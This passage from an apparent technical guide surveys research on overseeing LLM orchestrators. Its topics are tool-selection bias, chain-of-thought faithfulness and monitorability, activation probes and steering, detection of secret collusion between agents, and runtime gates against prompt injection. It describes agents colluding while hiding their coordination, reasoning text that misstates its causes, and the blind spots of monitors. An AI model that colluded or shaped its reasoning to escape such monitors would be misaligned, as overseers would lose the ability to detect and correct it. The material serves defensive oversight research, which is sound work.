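Descriptions can also improve choices when they contain the right facts. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) measured how often models chose a tool with more access than the task required. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B. Adding each tool's privilege class and cost to its description cut Qwen's rate by 19.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 3.3, but made no measurable difference to Claude's already low rate.

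### What moves the choice in 2026 models

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found 169 tools named `send_email` in public registries, with 78 different sets of parameters (the named fields a tool accepts). In August and September 2026, they then ran controlled comparisons on five models, changing the server name, tool name, description or parameters one at a time, with 50 requests for each of five tasks.

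They separated the effect of the change from the effect of list order with a conditional logit model:

Pr(choose tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here x is 1 for a tool with one version of the feature and 0 for a tool with the other, β is the effect of the feature, and γ is the effect of the position. A β of 2 multiplies the odds of selection by e², or about 7.4.

When models chose among three tools, the tools' parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. Models usually chose tools with separate fields, such as `owner` and `repo`, over tools with a single combined one. Descriptions that explained the parameters helped in 21 of 30 comparisons and never measurably hurt. Tool names had a measurable effect in only 6 of 29.

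This seems to conflict with *BiasBusters*, where scrambling parameters alone had the least effect. But Blankenstein and colleagues randomized the text explaining each parameter, while Li, Qiao and Gao changed the parameters' names and structure. In the latter study, renaming an email tool's `to` field `recipient_id` cut the tool's selection rate to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the rate at 35% to 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an account number, which the request did not contain. The drop disappeared when the researchers added the same explanation of the field to both tools.

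A requirement in the request could outweigh order. When the request asked to copy in another person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time. But when that tool also had a field named `recipient_id`, three models chose it in only 53% to 67% of runs, so a misleading field name often led them to choose a tool that could not meet the request.

Order effects need to be measured in the system under test. Li, Qiao and Gao gave five models two tools that differed only in name, and on one task every model chose the tool listed first in at least 92% of runs. One of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, favored the second position in Wang's exploratory tests. Li, Qiao and Gao also turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, so an orchestrator that uses extended reasoning could behave differently.

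A tester can also plant a tool that the orchestrator ought to avoid. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) describes decoys that each have one flaw, such as a description revealing that the tool returns old, stored data. If the orchestrator calls that decoy for a task that needs current data, it failed to act on that information. In the refund case, a decoy records tool whose description says it omits product condition would test whether the orchestrator considers what a lookup leaves out.

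### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Many orchestrators write reasoning before a call, and a tester can also ask for an explanation afterward. *Faithfulness* is whether the stated reason caused the choice, and *monitorability* is whether a reader can use the text to predict or detect the behavior of interest.

Suppose the orchestrator in the refund case explains that it refused because the order is 34 days old and the limit is 30. If the rerun with "12 days old" produces a refund, the explanation is faithful on that point. But it does not help a reader looking for wrongful refusals, because the orchestrator never received the defect report.

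*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues from two experiments that evidence of faithfulness cannot replace evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analyzed code for security flaws. Measurements inside the model gave some evidence that a stated reasoning step influenced its verdicts. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded 59 analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but matched the human grade only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Of 34 incorrect analyses by three models, the jury marked only 4 as incorrect.

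In the other experiment, the researchers took multiple-choice questions and added a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly sorted all 22 cases in a balanced set into influenced and uninfluenced answers. But the influenced answers were exactly the wrong ones, so checking only whether each answer was correct would have worked equally well. Of the reasoning texts, 73% mentioned the expert, but this does not show that they described the expert's influence accurately. Seven attempts to locate that influence inside the answering model failed.

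The code experiment mainly shows that the jury was weak, and the expert experiment was too easy to need the reasoning text. Neither clearly shows one property without the other, but both support the narrower point about evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues propose that every claim about reasoning text come with a statement of which links are supported, unsupported or assumed. For an orchestrator, the statement might be that readers can predict its calls from its reasoning, but that nobody has tested whether the stated reasons cause those calls.

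### Measuring what explanations are worth

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Five other models predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

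(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the score would be 9/30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less than the model's own, so a model's own explanation seems to contain information that an outsider lacks.

However, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call their score a measure of faithfulness, but it directly measures how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's behavior, which is closer to monitorability as defined above. They tested simple judgments, so scores for tool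 calls could differ.

A more direct way to test a stated cause is to edit it in the input and check whether the behavior changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use an AI agent to do this automatically for about $1 to $2 per behavior. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The agent hypothesized that the parameter names `max` and `min` caused the error. When it renamed them `a` and `b`, the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The researchers also applied the method to reasoning models and found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

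Orchestrators often justify a choice by what the alternatives lack, for example "the other tool does not cover refunds". Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such claims on small open models that chose among short profiles of films or people. Applied to tools, the design would be:

1. Add the supposedly missing fact to the rejected tool's description and ask again.
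2. Add an irrelevant sentence of the same length there instead.
3. Add each sentence to a third tool that the model did not mention.

In one set of 387 items, adding the missing fact moved the choice more than adding the irrelevant sentence did, with odds about 3.6 times as high, but two other sets did not confirm this. The most reliable finding was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. Without the control of adding an irrelevant sentence to the named option, a tester could easily mistake the effect of editing a close competitor for the effect of the fact. In about 32% of specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model said was missing, so a tester should first check whether the stated reason is true.

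Testing faithfulness more fully requires several methods. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways that reasoning text can mislead:

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs to write the text, but the words do not describe its computation | Alter or remove parts of the text, and check whether performance falls as expected |
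| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the text, and check whether performance falls |

Monitorability needs its own tests. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds from earlier work. Applied to an orchestrator, they would check whether a reader can use its reasoning to tell that an edited description influenced the choice, to find a valid route to a correct result, or to detect misconduct that can be confirmed independently from its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that readers can miss a key influence even when the model could not have reached its answer without writing out its reasoning.

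Results for older models may not hold for current ones. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and was better able to control what appears in its reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Outside testers may also receive only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit hesitations and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A later section covers reasoning text as an input to live monitors.

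### When one reward trains several decisions

When a system like the Conductor, an orchestrator trained on final outcomes, fails a run, the single reward does not show whether the orchestrator split the task badly or assigned the parts badly.

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make both decisions in the same output. The reward is

R = b[(1 − α) + α(1 − c)] + (1 − b)S

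where b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is a small bonus of up to 0.10 for a well-formed plan that failed. With α at 0.1, a correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1. The training also gives separate credit to each turn, but the split and the assignments within a turn share the same credit.

The system averaged 77.0% across 13 tests, so mixed credit does not prevent good performance. But it does give an overseer less reason to assume that a routing habit must be useful because training produced it. The habit may have persisted only because it occurred alongside good splits. In the refund case, a reward of zero would discourage both the orchestrator's plan and its choice of specialists, even though the records specialist made the first omission.

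Cui and colleagues rule out one kind of habit, a learned preference for a brand name. During reinforcement learning, the orchestrator receives only labels such as "Worker 1", which the software reassigns for each episode.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) separates planning from the choice of workers. The planner first splits the task without information about the workers. It then receives a numerical summary of how well the available workers suit each subtask, and decides whether to use one worker or several and how they should interact. A separate program, the matcher, picks the workers.

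In training, the planner produces several splits and tries several collaboration plans for each. The following invented example has two of each and leaves out the penalty for cost:

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Average | Credit for the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Split B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

A split's credit is its average result minus the average across all splits, which is 0.25 here. A collaboration plan's credit is its result minus the average for its split, so the plans under split A get +0.5 and −0.5. If training had tried split A only with plan 2, the split would have looked as bad as split B.

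Wu and Lu compared versions of the system on eight sets of tasks. The version that made both decisions at once averaged 48.5%. Separating the decisions raised the average to 49.2%, adding the summary of worker suitability raised it to 49.6%, and adding separate credit raised it to 51.9%. They give no margins of error, so the smaller gains are weak evidence. With the learned splits and just one worker per subtask, the system still scored 50.4%, which suggests most of its performance came from the splits.

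The matcher may be the more useful part for oversight, because it chooses workers by their past performance instead of by their descriptions. Every worker first attempts the same set of test problems. A worker's score for a new subtask is the share of those problems it solved, with more weight on problems similar to the subtask. An auditor can recompute the score and see which results it depends on, provided the system also saves any later adjustments based on use.

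The matcher's picks succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for always using the best single worker. On types of task missing from the test problems, the matcher had almost no advantage (75.5% versus 75.3%). A records specialist could also score well on orders without defects and still fail in the refund case, so the test problems need to include the conditions that matter.

A tester can apply the same nested comparison to an orchestrator that splits a task and assigns the parts to workers in a single step. The tester saves several of its splits, runs each with the original assignment and with random alternatives, and compares the results. If changing the split affects the results much more than changing the workers, the assignments are unlikely to explain good or bad performance.

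## Reading the choice of tool from inside the model

Tests from outside can show that a tool's description or its place in the list affects an orchestrator's choice, but they give no information about a particular call until the model has written it. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can also save and change its hidden states while it processes a prompt. Researchers have used this access to study the choice of which tool to call separately from the decision whether to call one at all.

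### Probes, steering and patching

A language model has a hidden state at every position in the text, and each layer adds to it. The last position of the prompt matters most here because the model computes the probabilities for its next token from the hidden state there.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score, such as the probability that the next step needs a tool. Researchers fit the weights to labeled examples. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. For example, after a model processes a refund request, its hidden states will reflect refunds whatever it does next.

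*Steering* adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to a hidden state while the model runs. If the model's behavior changes as predicted, and a random vector of the same magnitude has no such effect, the chosen vector captures something that influences the behavior.

*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Suppose the first run ended in a tool call and the second did not. If copying one state makes the second run end in a call too, that state was enough to produce the call. This is like replacing a message in a counterfactual rerun, but inside a single model.

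### A vector for each tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, use a very simple method to read the choice of tool. For each tool, they take two or three requests that should lead to a call, save the hidden state h at the last position of each prompt, and average them:

v = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

The result, v, is the tool's vector. To predict which tool a new request needs, they compare the request's hidden state with every tool vector by cosine similarity,

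cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

and pick the tool with the highest value. Here h · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. To steer the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they add the difference between the two tool vectors to the hidden state:

h_new = h + α(v_b − v_a)

The number α sets the strength, which was 0.7 in most of their tests.

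Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two requests that need an order lookup produce (4, 1) and (2, 1), so the lookup tool's vector is their average, (3, 1). Two requests that need an email produce (1, 3) and (1, 5), so the email tool's vector is (1, 4). The email vector minus the lookup vector is (−2, 3). If a new request produces (2, 1), steering it toward email with a strength of 0.7 gives (2, 1) + 0.7 × (−2, 3) = (0.6, 3.1).

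| Hidden state | Similarity to lookup | Similarity to email |
|---|---|---|
| New request, (2, 1) | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| After steering, (0.6, 3.1) | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The method would predict a lookup for the new request, and steering moves the state close to the email tool's vector. Vectors in real models are much longer (2,560 numbers in Gemma 3 4B), but the arithmetic is the same and takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

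### How often steering changes the call

Wu and colleagues tested eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on a list of 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. Steering made the models write the target's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210. Most targets did not suit the request, so these figures measure control over the tool's name, not whether the new call made sense.

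Many of the failures occur because the software steers only once, at the last layer, so it directly changes only the first token of the tool's name. Four of the tools had names that began with "get", such as `get_weather` and `get_news`. When the researchers steered a weather request toward `get_news`, the model wrote "get", as it would have done anyway, and then finished the name with "weather". For this reason, at most 165 of the 210 pairs could switch.

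Longer tool lists contain more names that start alike. In the three models that Wu and colleagues tested with up to 150 tools, the share of switched calls fell from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150. In at least 90% of the failures, the model wrote the first word of the target's name and then completed a different tool's name.

At the last layer, then, steering seems to do little more than force the model to output a particular word, but it does more in earlier layers. Wu and colleagues compared their steering vector with one that only raises the score of the target tool's name. In the middle layers of three models, their vector switched more calls. They also removed every part of their vector that directly raises a tool name's score. In the middle layers, where its advantage had been largest, 92% to 100% of the switches remained, while at the last layer almost none did. This is good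 evidence that part of the choice exists before the model selects the words.

The method works less well under realistic conditions. In stored conversations from τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service, steering switched 31% to 43% of tool calls.

### The request or the choice

A method can identify the right tool from a hidden state without detecting any choice by the model. Anyone who reads "Where is my order?" can tell that it calls for a lookup, and the hidden state may simply reflect the question. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the requests to a text encoder, a small model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. The encoder did not see the list of tools and does not call any. On MetaTool, a test with ten similar tools for each request, it identified the right tool for 75% of 995 requests. Using the hidden states of three language models instead gave 43%,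 72% and 77%. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the method reads the model's choice, and someone who only wants to know which tool a request needs may not need hidden states.

Shuffling the list of tools separates the two explanations better, because the model's answer sometimes changes while the request stays the same. A method that tracks the choice should match the answer the model gave for that particular order. For Gemma 3 4B, the method matched that answer 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B, it matched each answer 76 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of 92 to 80 was too small to pass the test that Wu and colleagues had set in advance. The results are fair evidence that the last-layer hidden state reflects the model's own choice in one of the three models, Gemma 3 4B.

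### Warning of a wrong call

If a request is almost equally similar to two tool vectors, the model might be more likely to choose the wrong tool. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a small gap between the two highest similarities as a warning. In the invented example, the gap is 0.99 − 0.65 = 0.34.

The signal is evaluated by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong call as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold an operator chooses, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms there will be.

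On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, the gap predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models. However, each model made only 10 to 19 errors in almost 500 calls, and Wu and colleagues found a simpler explanation for most of the result. They had built some tools' vectors from the tools' descriptions because those tools had no other example request. Nearly all the errors occurred on lists where at least two tools had example requests. Flagging these lists, without using any model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within these lists, the gap had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.63, so it is a weak warning signal at best.

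The paper originally included a fourth model, Qwen 3 4B, with 61 errors. Wu and colleagues later found that all 61 came from answers cut off by a length limit while the model was still reasoning. Their software had counted a tool named in the unfinished reasoning as the model's call. Anyone who tests a warning signal should therefore first read a sample of the recorded errors to check whether they are real.

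MetaTool is a better test because every tool has example requests and each model made more than 250 errors. Holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have caught 56%, 34% and 59% of the errors in the three models. For Gemma 3 4B, this would have stopped about 158 wrong calls and 140 correct ones. Using the model's output probabilities for the first tokens of the two most likely tool names instead would have caught 53%, 55% and 64% of the errors, and it requires no tool vectors.

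Using the vectors to correct calls didn't help. On the Berkeley test, replacing the riskiest calls with the tool whose vector was closest lowered every model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues also tried this on 20 live airline tasks, replacing the model's tool with the one the vectors indicated whenever the two differed and their formats were compatible. Across five models, the change ranged from six fewer completed tasks to one more (−30 to +5 percentage points). None of these changes was statistically significant, and 20 tasks are too few to detect a small benefit.

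### Whether to call a tool at all

A model decides whether to call a tool before it decides which one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies the first of these decisions, mainly in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The first token this model generates is either a marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply, so a single prediction reveals the decision.

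The researchers found that changing one verb in a coding request could reverse the model's decision about whether to call a tool. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The researchers collected 500 pairs of prompts in which only the verb differed and the decision flipped, and kept 200 of them for testing.

They then used activation patching, copying one hidden state at a time from the "write" run into the "discuss" run. The verb's position mattered in early layers, and the last position of the prompt mattered in later layers. At layer 24, copying the state at the last position restored the call in every held-out pair.

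From the other 300 pairs, Gong and colleagues calculated the average difference at that layer and position:

μ = average of (h_call − h_text)

Adding μ to the hidden state made the model call a tool on every held-out prompt it had answered with text, and subtracting μ stopped every call. These are easy cases, since the researchers had kept only pairs of prompts in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool.

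Gong and colleagues ran a harder test on τ²-Bench conversations about telecom support, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. They used the vector from the coding prompts unchanged, at 200 decision points for each intervention.

| Intervention | Effect measured | Tool-call vector | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vector where the model would call a tool | Calls stopped | 36.7% | 1.5% |
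| Add the vector where the model would reply in text | Calls induced | 70.0% | 0.0% |

A vector estimated from one-word changes in coding requests thus also affects tool calls in long support conversations. But the model still made nearly two-thirds of the calls after the vector was removed, so something else must also contribute to the decision. An operator who wants to prevent a call should block it in ordinary software, which is much more reliable than subtracting the vector.

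Patching also restored the call on at least 93.5% of prompts in six other models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. The vector's effect varied more between models. On requests that implied a task without instructing the model to act, such as "Is it true that…?", subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of calls in Qwen3-8B but only 35.5% in Granite-3.3-8B.

### A default to call

Gong and colleagues found that the prompt around the request already makes a tool call likely, and that words like "discuss" suppress the call, rather than words like "write" triggering it.

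The prompt had three parts besides the request: instructions about the model's role, descriptions of the tools, and a template showing the format of a tool call. The researchers removed different parts and measured the average probability that the model would start a tool call.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyze |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 85% | 0.4% |
| No format template | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
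| No tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

With the template but no tool descriptions, the model opened a tool call almost every time, even though the user had asked for a discussion. The template makes calling a tool the default, and the tool descriptions make the model more sensitive to the request. The default also depends on the user giving a task, since empty messages and unrelated questions led to no calls.

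Gong and colleagues used transcoders to find what suppresses the call. A transcoder is an extra network that approximates part of a layer's computation as a sum of many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can look at which texts activate each feature. In layers 20 to 23, the features that were more active on "discuss" requests accounted for about twice as much of the difference between the two kinds of request as those that were more active on "write" requests. When the researchers set the five strongest suppressing features of the 655,360 features to zero, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the analysis requests, up from none. These five features therefore account for some of the suppression, but most of it remains without them.

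If a model makes unnecessary calls, the format template may be worth checking along with the request and the tool descriptions, because changing the template alone might change how often the model uses tools. The evidence for the template's role comes from one model, on coding requests selected because the verb mattered, so it is worth testing in the system being developed. Gong and colleagues also did not examine whether the calls were appropriate.

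### Probes for tool need and tool risk

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a warning system they developed at the bank Barclays. Before the model acts at each step, one probe estimates whether the step needs a tool and another estimates whether the tool action would be low, medium or high risk. A *sparse autoencoder* first converts each of the model's hidden states into a long list of features, most of them zero, and the probes use these features as input. Another language model labels some of the features by summarizing the texts that activate them most. The labels are meant to give an auditor named reasons for a warning, not just a score.

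The researchers trained the probes for two open-weight models on multi-step conversations from an NVIDIA dataset. The table shows these probes' results on held-out steps, alongside the results of probes that use the hidden states directly and of always guessing the most common answer.

| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool need:** sparse features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Hidden states directly | 81.8% | 81.0% |
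| Always guessing "tool needed" | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| **Tool risk:** sparse features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Hidden states directly | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Always guessing "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The tool-need probe clearly does better than guessing. The risk probe scores higher, at 90%, but always answering "low" would score almost as well. It still finds 49 of 69 high-risk actions for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using keywords for kinds of tools, so ordinary code can look up the level once the model has written a call. The probe's advantage is that it can flag the risk before then.

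The labels for whether a step needed a tool came from the dataset, not from the model's behavior, so the probe might be useful for finding missed calls. In replays of the held-out conversations, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75% of these failures. It had detected 74% of all the steps that needed a tool, so it seems to work about equally well whether or not the model makes the call. This suggests that the probe detects what the task requires more than what the model has decided. It also raised false alarms on 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

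Without retraining, the tool-need probe was right on 87.7% of steps in the Berkeley test for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The models' reported error rates imply that about 88% of those steps needed a tool, so always guessing "tool needed" would have been about as accurate as the probe for GPT-OSS and more accurate for Gemma.

Tatsat and Shater also ran an *ablation*, setting the most important features to zero and rerunning the probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed 4 of the probe's 10 answers for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. Removing random features had a negligible effect. The ablation changed only the probe's input, not the model's behavior, so it identifies features the probe relies on but not features that cause tool calls. The steering experiments by Wu, Gong and their colleagues do test causes, because they change the running model.

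Using the named features lowers accuracy on tool need by 6 to 10 percentage points, and it's not clear that they help an auditor much. For GPT-OSS, the strongest features for tool need had labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language", which may describe the subject of the conversation. Some of the risk features are easier to interpret, such as "usernames, passwords, authentication" for Gemma.

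In the refund case, a tool-need probe might flag a missing call at step 7 if the verifier were about to approve the refusal without querying the order database. A rule that checks the trace for that query would be simpler and more reliable. Neither would help at step 4, where the specialist makes the right call but leaves out part of the result.

### Probes on several agents at once

Some failures depend on several agents acting together. In secret collusion, agents coordinate toward an outcome the operator did not approve, and each of their messages may look harmless. To detect this, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues apply a probe to each agent's hidden states and combine the scores for the group (*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, 2026).

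The simplest way to combine the scores is to take the highest one. A method that Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapted from statistics also finds the likely group. For each possible set of *k* suspects among *n* agents, it calculates

(suspects' average − others' average) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k))

and picks the set with the highest value. Suppose four agents have scores of 3.0, 2.8, 0.2 and 0. Treating the first agent alone as a suspect gives 1.73, the first two give 2.80, and the first three give 1.73, so the method picks the first two.

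Rose and colleagues trained their probes on simulated committees and then tested them on blackjack games in which some agents secretly signaled information about the cards. The best method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Given examples from the committees and asked to judge the blackjack transcripts, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. But no way of combining scores was best on every task, so an operator would not know in advance which to choose. The probes also transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to. In one of these settings, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases, so a monitor that reads only text would have had little evidence of it.

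Mohsin and Rahman noticed that every colluder in the training data had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction alone. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused. They also gave some agents identical prompts and a free choice, and trained a probe to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. All the agents ran on Qwen3-14B. The table shows how well each probe separated colluders from agents that refused.

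| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on colluders and honest agents, as in the earlier work | 0.46 |
| Trained with refusing agents as additional negative examples | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the context | 0.61 |
| Trained on free choices, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

A probe of the original kind could not tell colluders from agents that refused. The second probe seemed perfect but depended mostly on the text of the instructions. The last result is evidence that the hidden states also contain some information about the decision itself. Removing the instruction gives the probes unfamiliar input, which may make them look somewhat worse than they are. But even with the instruction in place, the probe trained on free choices caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

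Another detector, from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), averages the hidden states of normal agents and flags any agent that differs too much from the average. The code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman built their own version, which flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the agents that refused.

Their controls apply equally to probes for tool use:

1. Try to make the same prediction from the text alone, and from simple facts such as message length. Message length, speaking position, message count and group size together gave an AUROC of 0.88 for separating colluders from honest agents with no instruction.
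2. Include cases with the same input but different behavior. For tool choice, these could be repeated runs of one prompt that end in different calls.
3. Take the measurement before the outcome is in the context. After the committee had voted, a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.99.
4. Set the alarm threshold on normal runs of the system that will use it, and report how many failures the probe catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

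### Closed models, delegation and whole systems

Normally, only the company that makes a closed model can use these methods on it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's probes, which use the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes need little extra computation because the model computes those states anyway, but probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which is a concern for orchestrators because their context grows with every report. Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features and other internal methods in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its probes would transfer to other deployed systems.

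In a system that combines models from several companies, the operator may be able to read the hidden states of only some of them. Each model also needs its own vectors or probes. When Wu and colleagues applied a tool vector from a Gemma model directly to a Qwen model, it never changed which tool the Qwen model called.

None of these experiments tested an orchestrator's choice of specialist. Orchestrators often delegate through tool calls, so the methods might carry over. However, in the AOrchestra system of Ruan and colleagues, every delegation uses the same action and only the arguments differ, so a vector for the action's name could not distinguish one specialist from another. Wu and colleagues tried to steer an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool, and failed in all 30 attempts, although they intervened only at the end of the prompt. A system with a separate tool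 for each specialist would be easier to study, unless the tool names began alike, as `ask_records` and `ask_policy` do.

The effect of adding probes to a whole system is also unknown. The live airline tasks used one model at a time, and the collusion experiments used committees and games with no orchestrator to divide the work. A useful test would add probes to a complete system and measure whether people catch more failures than with the trace alone. It should include failures that did not come from a wrong choice of specialist or tool, such as the omission in the refund case.

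## Monitoring and stopping actions while the system runs

The probes in the previous section are one kind of monitor. Others read text, such as the arguments of a tool call, a message, a component's written reasoning or the whole trace. Whether a monitor raises an alarm in time depends first on what it receives. In the refund case, the alarm must come before step 8.

### Where a monitor can sit

| Position | What the monitor receives | What it can catch | What it would find in the refund case |
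|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Forbidden commands, wrong recipients, payments over a limit | An email to the right customer through a permitted tool, after the verifier's approval |
| Messages between components | A delegation or a report | Planted instructions, missing fields | "34 days old", which is true |
| One component's reasoning | The text it writes before acting | A stated plan to break a rule | A correct comparison of 34 days with a 30-day limit |
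| Whole trace | Every step so far | Combinations of steps | Both the defect and the refusal, if a rule or a reviewer compares them |

A rule applied at the tool call is the easiest to enforce, because ordinary code can block the call. But the rule can't take into account how the system arrived at the call.

A monitor on messages can act earlier. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a "dual firewall" for messages between agents. It converts incoming messages into a fixed format to strip out manipulative text, and limits outgoing messages to the detail the task requires. The firewall greatly reduced successful attacks in simulations. In the refund case, it could cause the failure if its format had no field for the condition of the goods.

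Monitoring a component's reasoning has limits, as an earlier section explained. The written reasoning may not reflect what causes the component's behavior, and even when it does, it cannot reveal facts the component never received.

Monitors that cover the whole trace can apply rules about sequences of actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that stores the run as a graph and checks each proposed action against logical rules. In its example, the monitor blocks an email because earlier steps show that it contains a secret and was influenced by untrusted material. A rule that checked only the email call could not detect this. Agent-Sentry, another system in the survey, compares a run with the action patterns of past legitimate runs. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of successful injections (attacks in which planted text takes control of an agent) and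 let through 95.1% of harmless runs. It probably would not catch the wrongly refused refund, because a correct refusal involves the same sequence of actions.

There is less evidence about monitors that check a whole trace than about gates that check single calls. *AgentTrust* (2026) combines 170 rules for single actions with detectors for seven multi-step attacks, but its tests used only single actions, so they could not measure what the multi-step detectors add.

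### A gate in front of the tools

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gate that checks every tool call before it runs:

1. Code around the model intercepts the call and suspends the agent.
2. The gate extracts all the text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It treats anything too deep or too long to extract fully as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input and paths to password files.
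4. It checks the call against policies the operator has set.
5. It allows calls of low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a policy, and holds those of high or critical risk for a person.

When a call is held, the reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for the alarm. The agent waits up to five minutes for an answer. An operator should decide beforehand whether the system refuses or allows the call if nobody answers in time, because this choice greatly changes how the system behaves.

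Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated test set. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes.

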